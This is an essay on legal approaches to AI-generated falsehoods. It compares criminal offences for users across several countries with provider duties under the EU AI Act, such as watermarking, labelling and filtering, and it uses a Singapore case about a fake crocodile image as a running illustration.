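# Punishing Users or Obligating Providers: Two Legal Responses to AI-Generated False Information

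## Where a law can act between an AI model and a reader

Some people use generative AI to mislead others with realistic text, images, audio and video. Governments can respond with two kinds of law. A *user offence* punishes a person for making or spreading fabricated content, meaning content that presents as real something that did not happen or was not said. A *provider duty* requires the supplier of an AI model or service to mark what the model produces, disclose that AI made it, or block certain outputs. Many countries now have both, so the practical question is what each adds to the other. A small criminal case in Singapore helps show where each could apply.

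On 20 August 2026, a landscaper took a photo of Pandan Reservoir, where he worked for a contractor of PUB, Singapore's national water agency. He used AI to add a crocodile to the water and told a colleague he had seen the animal there, according to the court report *5 weeks’ jail for man who used AI to create fake image* (Chua, 2026). The app was Google's Gemini, according to the charge sheets described in *Man charged over fake image of crocodile at Pandan Reservoir* (Tan, 2026). The story reached a supervisor, who feared for people on the water, and the picture was shared in a phone group that included PUB staff, according to *【真假之外】AI造图只为好玩？* (2026), an explainer in the Chinese-language daily Lianhe Zaobao. PUB and the National Parks Board stopped all water activities at the reservoir for two days and began a search, and the parks board hired a specialist to track the animal.

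PUB ran the picture through AI detection tools and got inconclusive results, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *PUB says AI detection tools gave 'inconclusive' results on Pandan Reservoir crocodile* (2026). Meanwhile, the landscaper had used the AI tool again to convince his supervisor that the picture was real. He admitted the picture was fake only when a PUB employee found screenshots of the AI chat on his phone. On 21 August he deleted the picture and Gemini's history log. PUB went to the police the same day, and they arrested him the next day.

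Prosecutors charged him with transmitting a false message and obstructing justice. In November he pleaded guilty to the false message charge and said he had made the picture for amusement and had not expected so much trouble, according to CNA's *Man pleads guilty after AI-generated crocodile image sparks search at Pandan Reservoir* (2026). On 3 December the court sentenced him to five weeks in jail, out of a possible three years, and took the deletions into account.

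This case was easy to solve because the landscaper had sent the crocodile picture to people who knew him. The authorities only had to establish that it was fake, which they did by checking his phone. If the picture had first appeared on an anonymous account, they would also have needed to find out who made it.

### From provider to reader

The party closest to the model is the *provider*, the company or person that develops an AI system or offers it to others. In the Pandan case, the provider was Google. A law can require a provider to add a *marking*, a machine-readable signal in or attached to a file that indicates AI made or altered it. A *watermark* is a marking embedded in the content itself. A detection tool can read it, but people usually can't see or hear it. *Provenance metadata* is a signed record attached to the file that lists which tool made the file and how it changed afterwards.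 A law can also require a *label*, a notice that a reader or viewer can see or hear, or a *filter*, a control that makes the system refuse a request or block an output. All of these work best when the provider stays involved. Someone who downloads an *open-weight model*, one whose files anyone can copy, run and modify, can often remove them.

After the provider, a law can act on the person who makes the content. The EU's AI Act calls anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority in a non-personal activity a *deployer*. Someone who makes a prank for their own amusement is probably not a deployer, so a duty that applies only to deployers would probably not cover them.

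It is harder to decide how a law should treat people who share false information. Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026), in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, a survey of misinformation law around the world from the National University of Singapore, separate people who share a falsehood knowingly from people who share it innocently. The supervisor at Pandan shared innocently and behaved well, because someone who believes there is a crocodile in a rowing lake ought to report it, but the report turned a workmates' joke into a two-day closure. Abbas and colleagues found that by 2025, 69 laws and policy measures applied to people who share false information unintentionally or carelessly, and 185 applied to people who share it knowingly.

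A *platform* is a service on which people publish content, such as a social network or video site. At this point, a law can require that content be removed, or that markings and labels stay with a file when someone uploads it. PUB has flagged online videos of a "super typhoon" wrecking Singapore as misinformation, and several have since come down. The crocodile fake reached officials by phone message within a day, so there was no public post to remove.

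Finally, a law can help the *reader* through media literacy lessons or official corrections. Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act lets the authorities attach a correction to a false post without removing it. At Pandan, the readers who mattered were the officials deciding whether to clear the water, and they could not safely wait for a correction.

One company can occupy several of these places. A search engine that writes its own summaries is both provider and publisher, and some social networks now offer image generators to their users.

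### Kinds of false content

Abbas and colleagues define *misinformation* as false or misleading information that someone shares without malicious intent. *Disinformation* is false or misleading information that someone creates or spreads to deceive, manipulate or advance an agenda. They also define *mal-information*, which is genuine information that someone uses to hurt a person. These definitions depend on the state of mind of the person sharing the information. The same crocodile image was arguably disinformation when the landscaper sent it and misinformation when the supervisor did.

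Even the landscaper is an awkward fit, because he meant to fool a colleague but, by his own account, meant no harm. Abbas and colleagues point out that knowing something is false does not establish an intention to deceive or to cause harm, and legislators have to decide which of these to require. In a parliamentary answer about the crocodile, Singapore's home affairs minister mentioned people who knowingly circulate false information "with the intention to cause alarm" and people who give false information to the authorities (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Verifying AI deepfake images in public reports following fake crocodile sighting*, 2026). The offence that prosecutors used requires only knowledge of falsity, as Lianhe Zaobao explained it, so doing it for amusement was no defence.

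A *deepfake* is an image, recording or video that someone has generated or altered with deep learning, the technique behind current AI. The crocodile picture fits this definition, though the deepfake laws that Abbas and colleagues describe mostly protect real people's faces, voices and bodies. People made realistic fakes with photo and video editors before deep learning, and AI has made them cheaper to produce in quantity.

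In the last kind of case, a person asks an honest question and the model presents something untrue as fact, which researchers call a *hallucination*. The user is not to blame, so a user offence that requires knowledge cannot apply, and only the provider is left to hold responsible. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich held in preliminary-injunction proceedings that Google could be directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. The court treated the summary as Google's own content rather than a reproduction of other people's pages, and Google is appealing. Users can also be held responsible when they pass on a hallucination without checking it. Abbas and colleagues note that many known cases concern invented sources in court filings, and that these have mostly led to a fine, a warning or a referral to the bar.

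### Falsity and origin

User offences require false information. To convict the landscaper, prosecutors had to prove that the picture was false and that he knew it. Many similar laws also require harm, or a likelihood of harm. How the picture was made makes no difference. A lawyer whom the fact-checkers interviewed for the Lianhe Zaobao article said the law does not set a separate standard because the tool was AI.

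This can make it hard to measure how well such laws work against AI-made falsehoods, because the authorities may never record which cases involved AI. In May 2026, a member of Singapore's parliament asked how many reports the police had received the previous year about AI-generated obscene images of real people. The police do not track how many of their obscene-material cases involve such images, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Police procedures in cases involving the circulation of AI-generated obscene images* (2026).

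Most provider duties concern a file's origin. A watermark or label indicates that AI made the file, but not whether the events it shows happened. Abbas and colleagues make this point about two of the best-known tools, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark SynthID and the open provenance standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which can verify where a file came from and whether anyone has modified it since.

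A duty to mark AI-generated content misses a great deal of falsehood, such as a fake made in an ordinary photo editor or a real photo with a false caption. It also burdens a great deal of content that deceives nobody, such as an AI-drawn illustration for a children's story. Its advantage is that no official has to decide what is true, which is the part of user offences that critics fear most.

Filters fit neither description. They operate before anyone has lied, so the provider has to predict which outputs will do harm, and the Pandan case suggests how little information the provider may have. A request to add a crocodile to a photo of a reservoir is almost always harmless. The landscaper's lie was what he told his colleague outside the app. Lianhe Zaobao illustrated its own article with a lifelike crocodile, captioned as an illustration, to show that a simple AI instruction can produce one.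 A filter strict enough to stop the landscaper's first request would probably have stopped the newspaper's too. The landscaper's second request may have revealed more, since he wanted to convince his supervisor that the picture was real, but Chua does not report what he typed.

Marking the picture as AI-generated might have worked better. PUB's detection tools gave inconclusive results, whereas a tool that reads a watermark has a definite signal to look for, if the watermark survives being sent through several phones. A visible label could have alerted the supervisor even earlier, if the landscaper had not cropped it out.

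### What governments have chosen so far

Abbas and colleagues collected 409 laws, decrees, drafts, codes and policy papers on false or harmful information online, dating from 1995 to 2025. Their search covered the 193 UN member states, several territories and one regional body. They selected instruments by purpose, whether or not the text used the phrase "fake news". They excluded general laws on defamation or hate speech unless these had a specific provision on false information. They then coded each instrument on more than 70 variables, including whom it targets and what powers it grants. They classed 271 of the 409 as binding law. The number of new instruments per year rose from 11 in 2016 to 71 in 2025.

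The classification has five models for binding laws and a sixth for non-binding policy. Many laws combine several models, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Model | What it involves | Approximate share of binding laws |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal harm prevention | Fines or prison for people who create or knowingly spread prohibited content | 45% |
| Platform systems governance | Duties on platforms, such as risk assessment, reporting and handling of complaints | 35% |
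| Truth-policing | A designated body decides whether a claim is true, typically with power to order correction or removal | 25% |
| Victim-centred rights and remedies | Criminal or civil remedies for victims of intimate-image abuse, impersonation and harmful deepfakes | 6% |
| Provenance regulation | Labels, watermarks or disclosure for AI-made content, or identity checks on platforms or users | 4% |
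| Resilience-based approaches | Media literacy and coordination between institutions | None (56 non-binding instruments) |

User offences correspond roughly to the criminal model and provider duties to the provenance model. By those figures, about 120 binding laws follow the criminal model and about eleven follow the provenance model. The gap could be wider, since the provenance row also includes identity checks, which have nothing to do with AI models. It could also be narrower, because the EU's AI Act is a single law that binds 27 countries. Abbas and colleagues also leave out state and provincial laws, an important omission for the United States, India, Australia and Nigeria.

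Legislators have mostly granted powers to punish. Of the 409 instruments, 287 (70%) provide for fines and 242 (59%) for imprisonment. Removal of content appears in 41%, mandatory correction in 26%, and an official power to determine truth in 25%. These percentages cover thirty years of government measures, including drafts, guidelines and measures no longer in force, so they don't measure a citizen's present risk of prison.

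Before 2016, 89% of instruments applied to people who create false content, but in 2023–2025 only 65% did. The proportion that applied to people who knowingly share it also fell, from 64% to 35%, while the proportion that applied to platforms rose from 38% to 69%. As Abbas and colleagues say, the targets have shifted upstream.

Governments are still adopting instruments to punish creators, even though these make up a falling share of new instruments. They accounted for 65% of the 184 new instruments in 2023–2025, or about 120 in three years, far more than in the whole period before 2016. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the newer approaches have generally supplemented the older ones.

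The study's coded variables list creators, platforms, media organisations and two types of sharer as regulated parties, but not AI providers, which are distinct from platforms. A law that requires a video site to handle complaints raises the platform figure but places no obligation on the company whose model made the video. Only 17 of the instruments from 2023–2025, or 9%, refer to deepfakes or synthetic content. The move towards regulating platforms is well documented, but the move towards regulating AI providers is recent and, at least in national law, still small.

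None of this shows whether the laws work, and a country with ten laws on false information may have no less of it than a country with one. Abbas and colleagues make no causal claims, and they name effectiveness as the largest gap in current knowledge.

### Three tests

To compare the two approaches on results takes three tests, and the crocodile is a convenient thing to try them on.

One concern is the loss of lawful speech. People can hold back for fear of legal trouble (a *chilling effect*), or a company that fears liability for what others say through it can block too much (*collateral censorship*). Offences aimed at users mainly risk a chilling effect. The lawyer in the Lianhe Zaobao article extended his warning to companies that plan publicity stunts, and some of them will drop ideas that no court would have punished. Filters risk collateral censorship, as the newspaper's own crocodile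 example suggests.

The two approaches also differ in what enforcement requires. For a user offence, the police must find the person and prove what they knew, which took two days and a confession at Pandan. A provider duty is enforceable only if a regulator can check that the provider complied and the marking is still readable when someone needs it.

The remaining test is whether a law reduces the harm, which is easy to confuse with whether it can be enforced. A court can convict someone, or a provider can add a watermark that nobody reads, without reducing the harm. At Pandan, the harm was the closure of a reservoir and a search for an animal that did not exist, and the sentence came more than three months after both had ended. Any good the sentence does has to come through *deterrence*, meaning that other people decide not to send such pictures because they expect to be punished. A label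 would have had to take effect much earlier, before the supervisor passed the picture on.

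## What the statutes punish users for

A jail term can deter only conduct that a statute covers, and user offences differ widely in what they cover. An offence consists of *elements*, the separate facts a prosecutor has to prove, such as an act, a state of mind and a harm. Leaving out an element broadens the offence and makes convictions easier, but it also exposes more harmless speech to prosecution.

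The table compares eight provisions from six countries. The penalties are the maximums for an individual.

| Provision | Act | State of mind | Harm | Maximum penalty | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Criminal Law art. 291a | Spreading false reports of danger, epidemic, disaster or police emergency | Knowledge | Serious disruption of social order | 3 years; 7 for serious consequences | November 2015 |
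| China, public security penalties law | Spreading rumours or false alarms | Intent | Disturbance of public order | 10 days' detention and 1,000 yuan | January 2026 (current version) |
| Singapore, false message (s. 14D) | Transmitting a false or fabricated message | Knowledge | None | 3 years and S$10,000 | January 2020 |
| Singapore, online falsehoods (POFMA s. 7) | Any act done to communicate a false statement of fact in Singapore | Knowledge or reason to believe | Likely harm to a listed public interest | 5 years and S$50,000; 10 years and S$100,000 with bots or fake accounts | October 2019 |
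| Minnesota, s. 609.771 | Disseminating a deepfake, or contracting to, in set periods before votes | Knowledge or reckless disregard, plus intent to injure a candidate or influence an election | Intended only | 90 days and $1,000; 5 years and $10,000 for a repeat offence | 2023, amended 2024 |
| Italy, Criminal Code art. 612-quater | Spreading deceptive AI-made or AI-altered images, video or voices without the person's consent | Intent | Actual unjust harm to a person | 5 years (minimum 1) | October 2025 |
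| United Kingdom, Online Safety Act s. 179 | Sending a message with false information | Knowledge, plus intent to harm | Intended only | 6 months and a fine | January 2024 |
| South Korea, Public Official Election Act art. 82-8 | Making, editing or spreading realistic AI-made audio, images or video in the 90 days before an election | For campaigning | None | 7 years, or a fine of 50 million won | January 2024 |

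The social media company X has sued to overturn Minnesota's provision, and the state's attorney general has asked the federal judge to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

### One fake recording under eight provisions

Suppose a man clones the voice of a candidate for the legislature, makes a recording in which she admits taking a bribe, and posts it a week before the vote.

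In South Korea, a person who uses a fake recording of a candidate to campaign commits an offence, and the prosecutor does not need to show that anybody believed the recording. In Minnesota, the prosecutor must also prove that the person meant to injure the candidate or influence the result, which would be easy if they were campaigning. Yet the maximum sentence for a first offence is 90 days in Minnesota, compared with seven years in South Korea.

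Singapore's prosecutors could choose between two offences. The false-message offence requires only that the accused knew the recording was false. Section 7 of the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) also requires that the recording be likely to cause a listed harm, such as influencing the outcome of a parliamentary election.

Italy's offence applies only if the recording caused the candidate unjust harm. Prosecutors generally need a complaint from her before they can act, but they can proceed without one in some cases, for example when the victim is a public authority targeted because of its functions.

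The British offence may not cover a man who only wanted to take votes from the candidate. Under the Act's part on *Communications offences*, the sender must have intended to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to someone likely to encounter the message. However, older British election law has its own offence of making false statements about a candidate's character.

China's Article 291a probably does not apply, because it covers only four subjects and bribery is not one of them. The police could turn to the public security law, which has no such limit, or to defamation.

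### The act and the falsehood

Most of these provisions punish sharing content but not creating it. Someone who clones a voice and keeps the file on their phone commits no offence under the British, Italian or Minnesota provisions. South Korea's ban also covers production if the purpose is campaigning. Section 7 of POFMA applies to any act "in order to communicate" a falsehood in Singapore, which could include preparing a picture for someone else to post.

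Small differences in the verb also matter. Minnesota makes it an offence to "disseminate" a deepfake, but the section does not define the word. The Minnesota Secretary of State's public leaflet, *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024), describes the offender as someone who "widely shares" a deepfake, which is narrower than the statute's wording. By contrast, POFMA specifies that a statement is communicated once it is available to one end-user in Singapore by internet or text message.

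Singapore's false-message offence, section 14D of the *Miscellaneous Offences (Public Order and Nuisance) Act 1906* (Singapore Statutes Online), covers any writing, image or sound sent by telecommunications. The landscaper in the Pandan Reservoir case therefore committed the offence by sending his crocodile picture, but it would not have covered the same lie told in person.

The provisions also differ in what they treat as false, and POFMA has the widest definition. Section 2 of the *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online) treats a misleading statement as false, even if only part of it misleads or it misleads only in context. A genuine photograph with a misleading caption therefore qualifies, as does an article with one wrong sentence. However, the Act limits statements of fact to those a reasonable person would take as representations of fact,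 which excludes opinion and obvious exaggeration.

The deepfake provisions instead concern whether a recording or image is authentic. Minnesota's definition requires a depiction of speech or conduct that did not happen, realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe it did. Italy requires that the content be capable of deceiving people about its genuineness. A court can usually decide this without ruling on any political claim, which is an advantage over POFMA. However, the offence can cover a message that is true in substance. A cloned voice reading out a candidate's own published manifesto would arguably count as a deepfake in Minnesota, because she never spoke the words.

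### What the sender knew and wanted

State of mind is the main element that separates liars from people who made a mistake. The British offence has the strictest requirement of the eight, since the sender must know the information is false and intend harm. Singapore's false-message offence requires only knowledge that the message is false. Italy's statute does not mention a state of mind, but Italian criminal law requires intent for serious offences unless the statute provides otherwise.

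Recklessness is a lower standard than knowledge and means going ahead despite being aware of a serious risk. Minnesota applies this standard to whether a person knew an item was a deepfake. Its original 2023 law also covered people who should have known, according to the Secretary of State's leaflet, so it could have applied to someone who never considered the possibility. In 2024 the legislature replaced those words with "reckless disregard", which protects supporters who are merely gullible.

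POFMA's "reason to believe" standard is closer to Minnesota's old wording. A person can commit the offence without knowing that a statement is false, if the facts they had gave them reason to believe it was. But the prosecutor must also show that public harm was likely, which Singapore's false-message offence does not require, so neither offence is simply stricter than the other.

Abbas and colleagues report that several countries have gone further, especially during the Covid pandemic, by creating offences that need no proof of malicious intent. They give Uzbekistan's 2020 amendment to its criminal code as an example.

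### Harm that happens, harm that might

Italy's law requires actual harm. China's Article 291a requires that the false report seriously disrupted social order, and raises the maximum sentence from three years to seven if the consequences were serious. These offences are the hardest to prove because a prosecutor must link a particular post to a particular result, and a fake that the authorities debunk within an hour may cause too little disruption to qualify.

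Section 7 of POFMA, as published on Singapore Statutes Online, requires only that one of six kinds of harm be likely. Some are fairly concrete, such as prejudice to public health or safety. The last is a loss of public confidence in how the government or a state body performs its duties, and nearly any serious false accusation against a ministry could qualify. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Man To Be Charged With Offences Under The Penal Code* (2026), prosecutors brought three section 7 charges against a man in March 2026 over TikTok videos, one of which claimed that the government could trace votes to penalise voters. A false claim of that kind could frighten people away from voting freely. But the public-confidence element also means that the offence protects the government's reputation.

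Laws elsewhere often define harm vaguely. Abbas and colleagues found terms such as "public order", "public nuisance" or "disturbance" in 91 laws by 2025, and they warn that governments have used public order to justify rules that suppress human rights. Police in China can detain people for up to ten days, without a criminal trial, for spreading rumours that disturb public order.

The British and Minnesotan offences require the sender to intend harm but not to cause it, so a sender can be guilty even if nobody was fooled. A sender who causes a panic without intending to does not commit the offence. South Korea's ban and Singapore's false-message offence require neither intended nor actual harm.

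### Exceptions and time limits

None of the eight provisions has an express exception for satire, so any protection has to come from their other elements. In Minnesota, an obvious parody is not a deepfake, because no reasonable person would believe it. A realistic parody may still be punishable if the other elements are present. POFMA's reasonable-person test has a similar effect, but Singapore's false-message offence has no such test. Read literally, it covers a spoof image sent to a friend who knows it is a joke, so the sender's protection depends largely on prosecutors' restraint.

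Its one express defence, which parliament added in 2024, helps few private citizens. The sender must prove that the message had a legitimate purpose related to public order, public safety, national security or law enforcement. The Act's example is a government agency that sends fake phishing emails to teach people about scams.

News organisations are best protected in Britain, where the Act exempts recognised news publishers and licensed broadcasters. Everyone else has the defence of "reasonable excuse", which is flexible but hard to rely on in advance. Minnesota's statute exempts only broadcasters and cable systems that federal law obliges to carry a candidate's own advertisement, according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*. The statute has no exception for a news programme that shows a deepfake to expose it, although such a programme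 would normally lack the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result.

The effect of labelling a recording as fake also varies by statute. In Minnesota and Italy, a label may keep the recording outside the offence by making it unlikely to deceive. In South Korea, people may not campaign with such material during the 90 days before an election, even if they label it. At other times, they may use it if they label it.

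Time limits are a blunt way to narrow an offence. They confine the restriction to the weeks when a fake can do the most damage and there is the least time to correct it, which are also the weeks when people argue most about politics. Texas's law applies in the 30 days before an election. Minnesota's applies in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and once absentee voting has begun for a primary or general election. This appears to leave a gap between a summer primary and the start of absentee voting for November, and a fake posted in that gap could stay online until polling day.

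### How severe the penalties are

The offences that require the most proof do not carry the longest prison terms. The British offence requires prosecutors to prove the most about the sender's state of mind, but its maximum sentence is the shortest of the national laws in the table, apart from China's administrative detention. It can be tried only in the magistrates' courts, with a limit of six months, according to the barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row. South Korea's ban does not require proof of harm and carries up to seven years.

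POFMA raises its maximum prison term from five years to ten if the offender used a bot or an *inauthentic account*, one that misrepresents who controls it, to spread the false statement faster. This targets organised campaigns more than individual pranksters. Companies face fines of up to S$1 million.

Minnesota's law has consequences other than prison. A candidate for state or local office who breaks it forfeits the nomination or office, which may matter far more to a politician than a $1,000 fine. The attorney general, a county or city attorney, the person depicted or an injured candidate can also ask a court for an order against someone who is about to spread a deepfake. Such an order could prevent harm, but it also restrains speech before any criminal court has ruled on it.

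### What an AI-specific offence adds

Five of the eight provisions (the Chinese, Singaporean and British ones) are general offences that cover AI content without naming it. The wording of Singapore's false-message offence predates generative AI. An earlier telecommunications law already punished anyone who transmitted a message "which he knows to be false or fabricated", as the Parliament of Singapore's *Written representation 129* records. In 2020 prosecutors charged a man under the present offence for posting a false message about Covid restrictions in a Facebook group, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Man To Be Charged For Communicating False Information Relating To Covid-19* (2020).

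Italy and South Korea name AI in their offences. Minnesota's statute does not mention AI, though it is usually classed with theirs. It requires only that production of the content depend substantially on "technical means" rather than on another person's ability to impersonate someone, so it covers skilled conventional editing but not human mimicry.

Whether countries need such laws depends on what fraud, forgery and defamation already cover. Fraud usually requires an attempt to gain money or property or to cause someone a loss, forgery usually concerns documents, and defamation concerns reputation. A cloned recording of a popular singer endorsing a candidate she has never met would probably fall outside all three, because nobody has lost money, there is no false document, and an endorsement is unlikely to harm her reputation. She may have a civil claim over the use of her voice, but the misled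 voters have none. Minnesota's offence would apply, since the person depicted does not have to be a candidate.

Goldberg (2025), in *States Legislating Against Digital Deception*, tested the question more systematically for American campaign advertisements. Goldberg transcribed committee hearings on the new deepfake laws and compared the risks legislators described with those that existing laws address. The existing laws covered voter intimidation, conspiracies against rights, robocalls, fraudulent misrepresentation and interference with support for candidates. The legislators were worried about election security, candidates' reputations and voters' access to true information. The two sets of risks overlapped most on fraudulent misrepresentation. Goldberg concludes that deepfakes pose a different kind of risk and that new laws are necessary.

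This is good evidence of a gap in the law's coverage but weaker evidence that the gap matters, because legislators' fears about deepfakes do not show how often deepfakes mislead voters. Stewart and Littau, in *The Right to Lie with AI?* (2025), count at least 20 American states with laws on AI in election campaigns and suggest that legislators may be overreacting to a problem that existing law and technical measures could handle. They would rather have AI companies watermark their output and online services label it. Knowing more about what existing laws cover cannot settle the underlying question of whether a lie about a candidate that defrauds nobody and damages no reputation should be a crime.

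AI-specific wording has drawbacks. An Italian prosecutor has to prove that AI made or altered the content, which can be hard when detection tools give inconclusive results, as they did at Pandan. The laws also cover only certain media: images, video and voices in Italy; sounds, images and video in South Korea; and mainly recordings and pictures in Minnesota. A fake news article written by a chatbot falls outside all of them, or very nearly, so only the general offences remain.

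A country can avoid some of this by treating the use of AI as an aggravating factor in an existing crime. Abbas and colleagues describe how Peru did this in 2025. Prosecutors then prove the ordinary offence first, and if they can't prove the use of AI, the defendant can still be convicted but doesn't receive the heavier sentence.

### The case for punishing users

Defenders of these statutes argue that the same tool can make a children's illustration or a fake confession, so the law should apply to what a person does with the result and why. Ordinary users could then draw, joke and experiment without asking permission. Abbas and colleagues support part of this argument, writing that legislators should mainly ask whether someone acted with malicious intent, rather than whether the information was true or false.

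Legislators in Georgia defended a 2024 bill in similar terms, saying it targeted "the use of deceptive media in bad faith to influence elections". The bill would have made it a felony, punishable by at least two years in prison, to create or distribute AI-generated content with intent to manipulate an election. Stewart and Littau recount that opponents in the state senate called the bill an attack on memes, and that it died there without a vote.

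User offences also apply whatever tool the person used, including an open-weight model running on a home computer with its watermark stripped out. Provider duties are hard to apply in such cases.

The argument is sound, but it justifies only offences that require both intent and harm. The British offence comes closest. *Communications offences* sets out both a knowledge requirement and an intent requirement, and *The OSB and the Part 10 Comms Offences*, a briefing on the bill that became the Act, found that it would raise the threshold of criminality. But Higson-Bliss, a legal scholar at Keele University, argues that the new provisions will not overcome many of the problems of the earlier offences. Singapore's false-message offence requires neither harm nor intent to cause it, so its defenders have to rely on prosecutors to choose the right cases. Adding both requirements would bring it closer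 to the kind of offence the argument justifies, and would also make it harder to convict someone like the landscaper.

### Who falls outside

The *careless sharer* passes on a fake without checking it. Under the British offence, Singapore's false-message offence and Article 291a, a person who believes a message commits no crime by forwarding it. This protects honest people but leaves much of the spread unpunished, because a convincing fake spreads mainly through people who believe it. Minnesota's recklessness standard applies to a few careless sharers, provided they also meant to influence the election. POFMA's "reason to believe" standard could apply to more, but that would make people hesitate to share true stories they cannot verify.

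A statute's wording may cover a *foreign poster*. POFMA applies to acts "in or outside Singapore". The British offence applies abroad only to people who habitually live in England, Wales or Northern Ireland, and to bodies incorporated there. Minnesota's section has no rule on acts abroad. Even a suspect covered by the wording may be hard to bring to court, since extradition treaties commonly require an offence that carries at least a year in prison in both countries. Neither the British offence, at six months, nor a first offence in Minnesota, at 90 days, would meet that condition.

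None of these provisions can be enforced against a user who stays anonymous, because each one requires a defendant. POFMA's higher penalty for inauthentic accounts gives people a reason to avoid such accounts only if they expect the police to identify them.

The last gap is chatbot hallucination, which leaves only the provider to hold responsible. POFMA makes it an offence to make or alter a bot with the intention of communicating a false statement of fact or enabling someone else to do so, but a company that knows its chatbot makes mistakes in general does not intend any particular one. The main offence, in section 7, fits little better. The company would need reason to believe that a specific statement was false and likely to cause one of the listed harms, and it usually learns what the chatbot said only after somebody complains.

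## What the statutes require of AI providers

Provider duties apply to the output of an AI system whether or not anyone uses it to lie, unlike user offences, which require a defendant who knew or intended something. Legislators have written four kinds of provider duty: to mark output, to supply a tool that reads the marking, to show a label, and to filter requests or outputs.

The EU now imposes all four duties, though it places the labelling duty on the organisation that uses a system rather than the company that supplies it. China, California, South Korea and India each impose a different combination.

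### Marking under the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate or alter audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-made. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", with some allowance for cost and the limits of each medium.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, marking content does not satisfy the paragraph unless the mark can be detected. A company that watermarks its images but gives nobody a way to read the watermark is in breach. The guidelines do not bind courts, but regulators will use them.

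The Act also requires that people get the information by the time they are first exposed to the content. For hidden markings, the Commission interprets first exposure as the moment someone opens the detection tool to check a file. Paragraph 2 therefore does not help readers who have no suspicions about the content.

Minor edits need no marking, and the Commission's examples include spellchecking, red-eye removal, noise reduction and translation. Summaries do need marking, as do photos into which AI has inserted an object that changes their meaning. The Pandan crocodile image fits that description. The duty does not cover source code, messages between machines, or strictly technical output that stays inside a company under safeguards. The Act also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.

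Providers must mark AI-generated content almost regardless of whether it could hurt anyone. In one of the Commission's examples, someone makes a deepfake for a personal Christmas card. The sender doesn't have to label it, but the provider must still mark the picture.

### Visible labels under the EU AI Act

Paragraph 4 requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is AI-made. They can't rely on the provider's hidden marking, because people must be able to notice the disclosure without any tool.

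The Act defines deepfakes much more broadly than most criminal statutes do. Its definition covers realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video of people, objects, places, animals and events. The Commission adds that the subject need not exist if it plausibly could, so an AI-made image of a crocodile in a reservoir counts, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. The Commission also says that the deployer need not intend to deceive anyone.

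The disclosure rule is lighter for satire, fiction and art, while the user offences have no such exception. The deployer must still disclose, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The lighter rule applies only if the work's satirical or artistic character is evident to the audience, and a work that both informs and entertains must carry the ordinary label.

Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission expects the review to include fact-checking, so checking only the grammar is not enough. If an AI system rewrites part of an article after an editor has approved it, the exemption no longer applies. This exemption is the only part of Article 50 that deals with accuracy, and it does so indirectly,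 by letting publishers omit the label if a person checks the facts.

Paragraph 4 places no duties on two large groups, private individuals and platforms that only carry what others have made. The Commission's list of exempt uses includes people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media, so pranksters are exempt. Someone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional and must label them. The Commission "strongly" encourages these platforms to preserve markings and labels, but the AI Act does not require it. The largest platforms have a separate duty under the EU's Digital Services Act to reduce systemic risks, and that Act lists prominent markings on deceptive images, audio and video as one way to do this.

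A provider can comply with these rules even if its chatbot gives false answers. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and paragraph 2 requires it to mark the text. Paragraph 4 does not apply to a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user, because the Commission treats the summary as unpublished.

### Dates, fines and regulators

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty in paragraph 2. Most of the image generators and chatbots in common use were on the market by August, so the duty has covered them only since 2 December. Deployers got no extra time for their labelling duties.

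Images, audio and video made before 2 August need no marking or label. For text on public matters, the rule depends on the date of publication, so an article generated in July and published in September needs a label unless an editor has reviewed it.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two.

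The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers that build both the model and the system on top of it, as well as AI systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest, according to the law firm Cobalt's summary of the amendments. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers are much stronger than those police have against an anonymous poster, and the companies are easy to find.

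### What the code of practice adds

Article 50 does not specify how "robust" a provider's watermark has to be. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns the Act's four adjectives, including "robust", into engineering tasks. Independent experts brought together by the Commission published the code in June. Signing it is voluntary. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission, and the signatories to the providers' section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

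Signatories agree to mark content with both digitally signed provenance metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique currently meets all four requirements. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Plain text of 200 tokens or fewer (roughly 150 English words), which includes most social media posts, needs no marking.

The detection tool must be free, although providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge very heavy users. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers always get free access. Providers may limit the plain-text watermark detector to verified experts because it is less accurate.

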